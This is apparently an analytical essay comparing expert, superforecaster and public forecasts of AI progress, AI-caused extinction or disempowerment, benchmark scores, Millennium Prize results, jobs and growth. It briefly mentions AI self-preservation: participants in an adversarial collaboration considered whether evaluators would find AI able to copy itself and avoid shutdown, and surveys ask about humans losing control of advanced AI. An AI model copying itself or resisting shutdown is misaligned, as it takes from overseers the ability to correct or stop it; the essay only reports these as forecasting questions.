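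The most likely explanation is that the XPT and LEAP selected different kinds of experts. In the XPT, 42% of experts across all fields, not just AI, had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. LEAP's panel is broader, and after weighting, only 12% of its experts have ties to the movement.

LEAP's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 20% for the XPT's median expert, and Hadshar gives 9% for its superforecasters. LEAP's experts are much closer to the XPT's superforecasters than to its experts, so much of the original gap between the XPT's two groups may have come from the choice of experts. A LEAP figure for superforecasters would show whether their forecasts have changed too.

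### Extinction

The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For 2030, the medians were 0.0001% (one in a million) among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. Metaculus forecasters gave 1.9% for 2100.

ESPAI's question is broader because it includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports these results for 2023:

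| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

ESPAI's answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate is twice as high, as it was in 2022. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. With an inconsistency this large, the difference between ESPAI's 5% and the 3% from the XPT's AI experts means very little.

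The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked at this group separately because of a common suspicion that worried researchers are more likely to answer the survey. Self-selection can have a large effect elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, who were asked a slightly altered version of the question before the event began.

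ESPAI's means are about two to three times its medians because a probability can't fall below zero. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it. If ten people answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%, almost the same as in ESPAI's main question. The two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of that mean. Changing the lowest answer from 0.1% to 0.0001% would reduce the mean by only about 0.01 points.

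The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher believes. The mean gives more weight to the worried minority, which matters if they might be right, but it changes little whether the skeptics are mild or extreme. The choice between median and mean also affects comparisons with the Delphi study. If that study's answers were as skewed as those to ESPAI's main question, its highest average of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%.

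### What company leaders have said

The best-known figure from a company leader is Dario Amodei's 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, his interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a "25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not define "badly" or say when this might happen. Since the two figures add up to 100%, "badly" may include any outcome that is less than very good.

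Amodei had earlier described the outcome more specifically, giving a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That doesn't necessarily mean extinction, but FRI's article on its AI-model dashboard presents his 25% as the chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades and contrasts it with the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050. Amodei does seem much more worried than LEAP's experts, but the two figures are for different outcomes, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more.

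Other prominent estimates have similar problems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. It gives Elon Musk's estimate as around 20%. Yann LeCun, who heads AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The XPT's AI experts gave extinction from AI a 1.1% chance by 2050, and LEAP's experts give a far less severe event a 2% chance by 2050. Differences in definition can't explain this gap, so Hubinger disagrees with most of the experts in both groups.

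### Why debate did not close the gap

Neither side changed its views much during the XPT's long debate. Hadshar's summary of the teams' written reasons shows that forecasters disagreed about more than when advanced AI would arrive. Some doubted that AI could kill people in remote places or would have any reason to. Others answered that it might have many methods, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once.

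When forecasters in the XPT's follow-up survey assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Different expectations about AGI therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working with eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics'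 median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find AI capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

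The skeptics and the concerned group agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But they differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

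FRI attributes much of this disagreement to different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct after humans arrived.

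## What the forecasts that can be checked show

LEAP is eighteen months old and few of its questions have reached their resolution dates, but AI has already passed several levels that panelists expected for 2026 or even 2030. Older surveys have longer records. Most groups of forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, while their forecasts about jobs and economic growth have been more accurate so far.

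### Tests of mathematics and coding

FRI told panelists in wave 1 that the best model had solved 19% of the problems on FrontierMath. The median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more, according to Murphy and colleagues. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The forecast is for the highest score by the start of 2031, so the answer can't fall below 94% unless FRI decides that a model had trained on the problems.

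Todd's own forecasts were also too low, and he gives two reasons. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress as adding points, when scores had been multiplying. The best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in April 2025 to about 40% at the end of the year. Adding another 21 points over the next eight or nine months gives 61%, while multiplying by the same factor again gives more than 80%, which is much closer to what happened.

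In LEAP's wave 4, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

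The small size of the test probably explains the difference. A reader commenting under FRI's post counted only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Eight out of 15 is 53%, so Todd is probably citing another run or model. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. The same reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller improvement than it looks from the percentages.

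In wave 8, FRI asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is shorter than its horizon at 50%. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The best measured figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd wrote in October that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track, though he cited no newer measurement.

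The experts' longer-range forecast already looks slow. They gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies that each doubling will take roughly three years, even though a single new model had just doubled the horizon.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

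The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving another by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The trade site Aigazine reports a figure of 20% for 2030.

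Other groups expected a longer wait. Todd reports that the median respondent in ESPAI's 2024 round expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, and he gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters, and it is stricter because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

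AI then solved two of the problems within three months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The computer-checked proof establishes two of the statements in the official problem, either of which is enough to solve it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, and a computer has checked that proof too.

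LEAP's question may still take a while to resolve. FRI needs a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution; otherwise the answer defaults to "No". The institute addressed the Riemann proof on December 4 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The prize rules also require publication and then at least two years of scrutiny, TVP World reports.

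If FRI waits for a prize, the 2027 version of its question will resolve "No" even for a solution found in 2026. But the criteria mention only a solution, so FRI could reasonably accept an earlier statement from the institute. FRI would also need three of five specialist mathematicians to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. The AI need not have worked alone, which matters for Navier–Stokes because the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper is presented as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

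Assuming the 2030 version resolves "Yes", a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. The experts' 60% forecast for 2040 would score 0.16.

One event is very weak evidence about the panel's accuracy, though. Even a calibrated forecaster would see 20% events happen one time in five, and would score 0.64 on each of them. The outcome favors someone who said 60% by 2030 over someone who said 20%, but only by three to one. It also isn't independent of the FrontierMath result, because both reflect the same improvement in mathematical reasoning. ESPAI's median of 2054 looks worse, but it doesn't show what chance respondents gave to 2026.

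### The records of the older surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy study of the XPT in September 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These are the probabilities each group had given in 2022 to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
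| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But language models generally improved faster than expected, so it's safer to treat the four results as close to a single piece of evidence, which favors the experts by about 3 to 1.

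Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Forecasts about climate technology are part of the reason experts did no better. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

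The typical forecaster in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. Short-run accuracy was unrelated to forecasters' views on existential risk.

AI experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI before the XPT. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Both groups forecast such low scores on the MATH benchmark that the actual score fell at the extreme upper end of their ranges.

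ESPAI's record differs between its 2016 and 2022 rounds. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded its forecasts for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Of the milestones he could grade against the 2016 forecasts, six had come earlier than the median year and six later. AI's continued failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds was the only result outside the experts' 90% range. Against the 2022 forecasts, nine milestones had come early and none late.

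That second count is partly an effect of timing. Alexander was writing about a year after the 2022 survey, and its earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet have come later than forecast. The stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI beat top poker players in 2019, for example, but respondents put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five others that they had placed four to ten years away.

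Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a reasonable-sounding number of years away rather than a date. Someone who always says that a fairly hard task is six years away could look accurate if asked in 2016 but not if asked in 2022. The data partly fit this, since the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later over the six years between the rounds.

Alexander also reports how Metaculus did on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but the margin on AI questions was about 70% as large as the margin on all questions. AI may be harder to predict, or the site may ask harder questions about it.

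The best recent record on benchmarks belongs to an open survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, had made for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
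| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence for that date, because respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well.

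### Jobs and growth

More capable AI doesn't immediately change the economy. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by FRI, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He used the comparison to explain why he expected self-driving taxis to spread slowly from city to city.

AI use at work has spread at roughly the pace panelists expected. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected generative AI to assist about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. FRI had given panelists a starting figure of 2%, so they expected the share to double. The researchers who produced that figure later revised their estimates to a range centered on 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, the share grew by about 40%, which means panelists underestimated its level but overestimated its growth.

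AI companies' revenue is the main exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, other AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year around 2030, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Experts expected growth of only about 4% even if AI progress is rapid. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment yet. But almost everyone expected little change by 2026, including many people who expect upheaval later, so the lack of a large effect so far doesn't favor either side.

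There are some early signs of trouble for young workers. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

An appendix to their paper compares their sample with LEAP's panel, which answered similar questions in February 2026:

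| Median expert forecast | Karger and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| GDP growth in 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |

LEAP's experts thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the other sample did, but expected only slightly more growth from it. Economists made up 57% of the other sample and 23% of LEAP's, but this can't fully explain the difference in probability, because economists alone also gave rapid progress a 10% chance in one survey and 20% in the other. LEAP's later survey dates may have contributed. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to it, rather than of how soon such AI will arrive. Someone could therefore have badly underestimated FrontierMath scores and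 still be right about GDP.

LEAP's experts differ most from company leaders on jobs. The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Neither forecast can be checked before 2030, and because Amodei said only that this could happen, lower unemployment would not clearly prove him wrong.

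The 2% forecast implies a sharp slowdown in the growth of white-collar jobs, but not mass unemployment. FRI measures white-collar work by six occupations, which together grew by 1.6% in the year to May 2024. Six years at that rate would add about 10%. Software developers hold more than a third of the jobs in the six occupations, so the outcome will depend heavily on them.

### Were company leaders only slightly too optimistic?

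Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. He writes that someone who expected leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The leaders' dated claims look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. By September 4, 2026, it had settled five forecasts and counted one as a hit. Only three of the five came from company leaders, and all three missed. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The one hit was a forecast of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by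 2025, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI.

These verdicts conflict mainly because they treat lateness differently. If AI did in 2026 what a leader had predicted for 2025, the forecast is a miss in the ledger but nearly right for Todd. A dated forecast that doesn't come true on time has failed, so the leaders should get no credit for accuracy on these three. But the size of the error matters too. LEAP's median expert was at least four years too slow on FrontierMath, and a leader whose prediction came true a year late would have been much closer. Being only a year late is a better defense for Amodei and Altman than for Musk, whose claim was far more sweeping.

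Todd's allowance is also more generous than "slightly" suggests, since it lets a predicted development take up to three times as long as forecast. In late 2025, the leaders expected human-level AI within about four years. Tripling that gives 2037, not far from the early end of the range that LEAP's experts consider likely.

The results also depend on which forecasts were chosen. Todd picked his own cases, and his finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress fits his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he marks down his own forecasts for the same fault. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than what leaders usually say. Todd's ranking of the groups is plausible for AI's abilities and revenue, but nobody has yet scored a representative sample of leaders' claims.

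### How LEAP's panel has changed its mind

LEAP's panelists have raised their expectations slightly since 2025. In waves 1 and 8, FRI asked them how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level means a much bigger impact than the one below it.

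The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves:

| Group | Wave 1 (mid-2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often thought likeliest rose from a technology of the decade in wave 1 to a technology of the century by wave 8.

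The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Between surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. FRI will never score these answers because it considers the question too subjective to resolve, so panelists could not win an accuracy prize by thinking harder about them. They gave their latest answers about four months before AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem.
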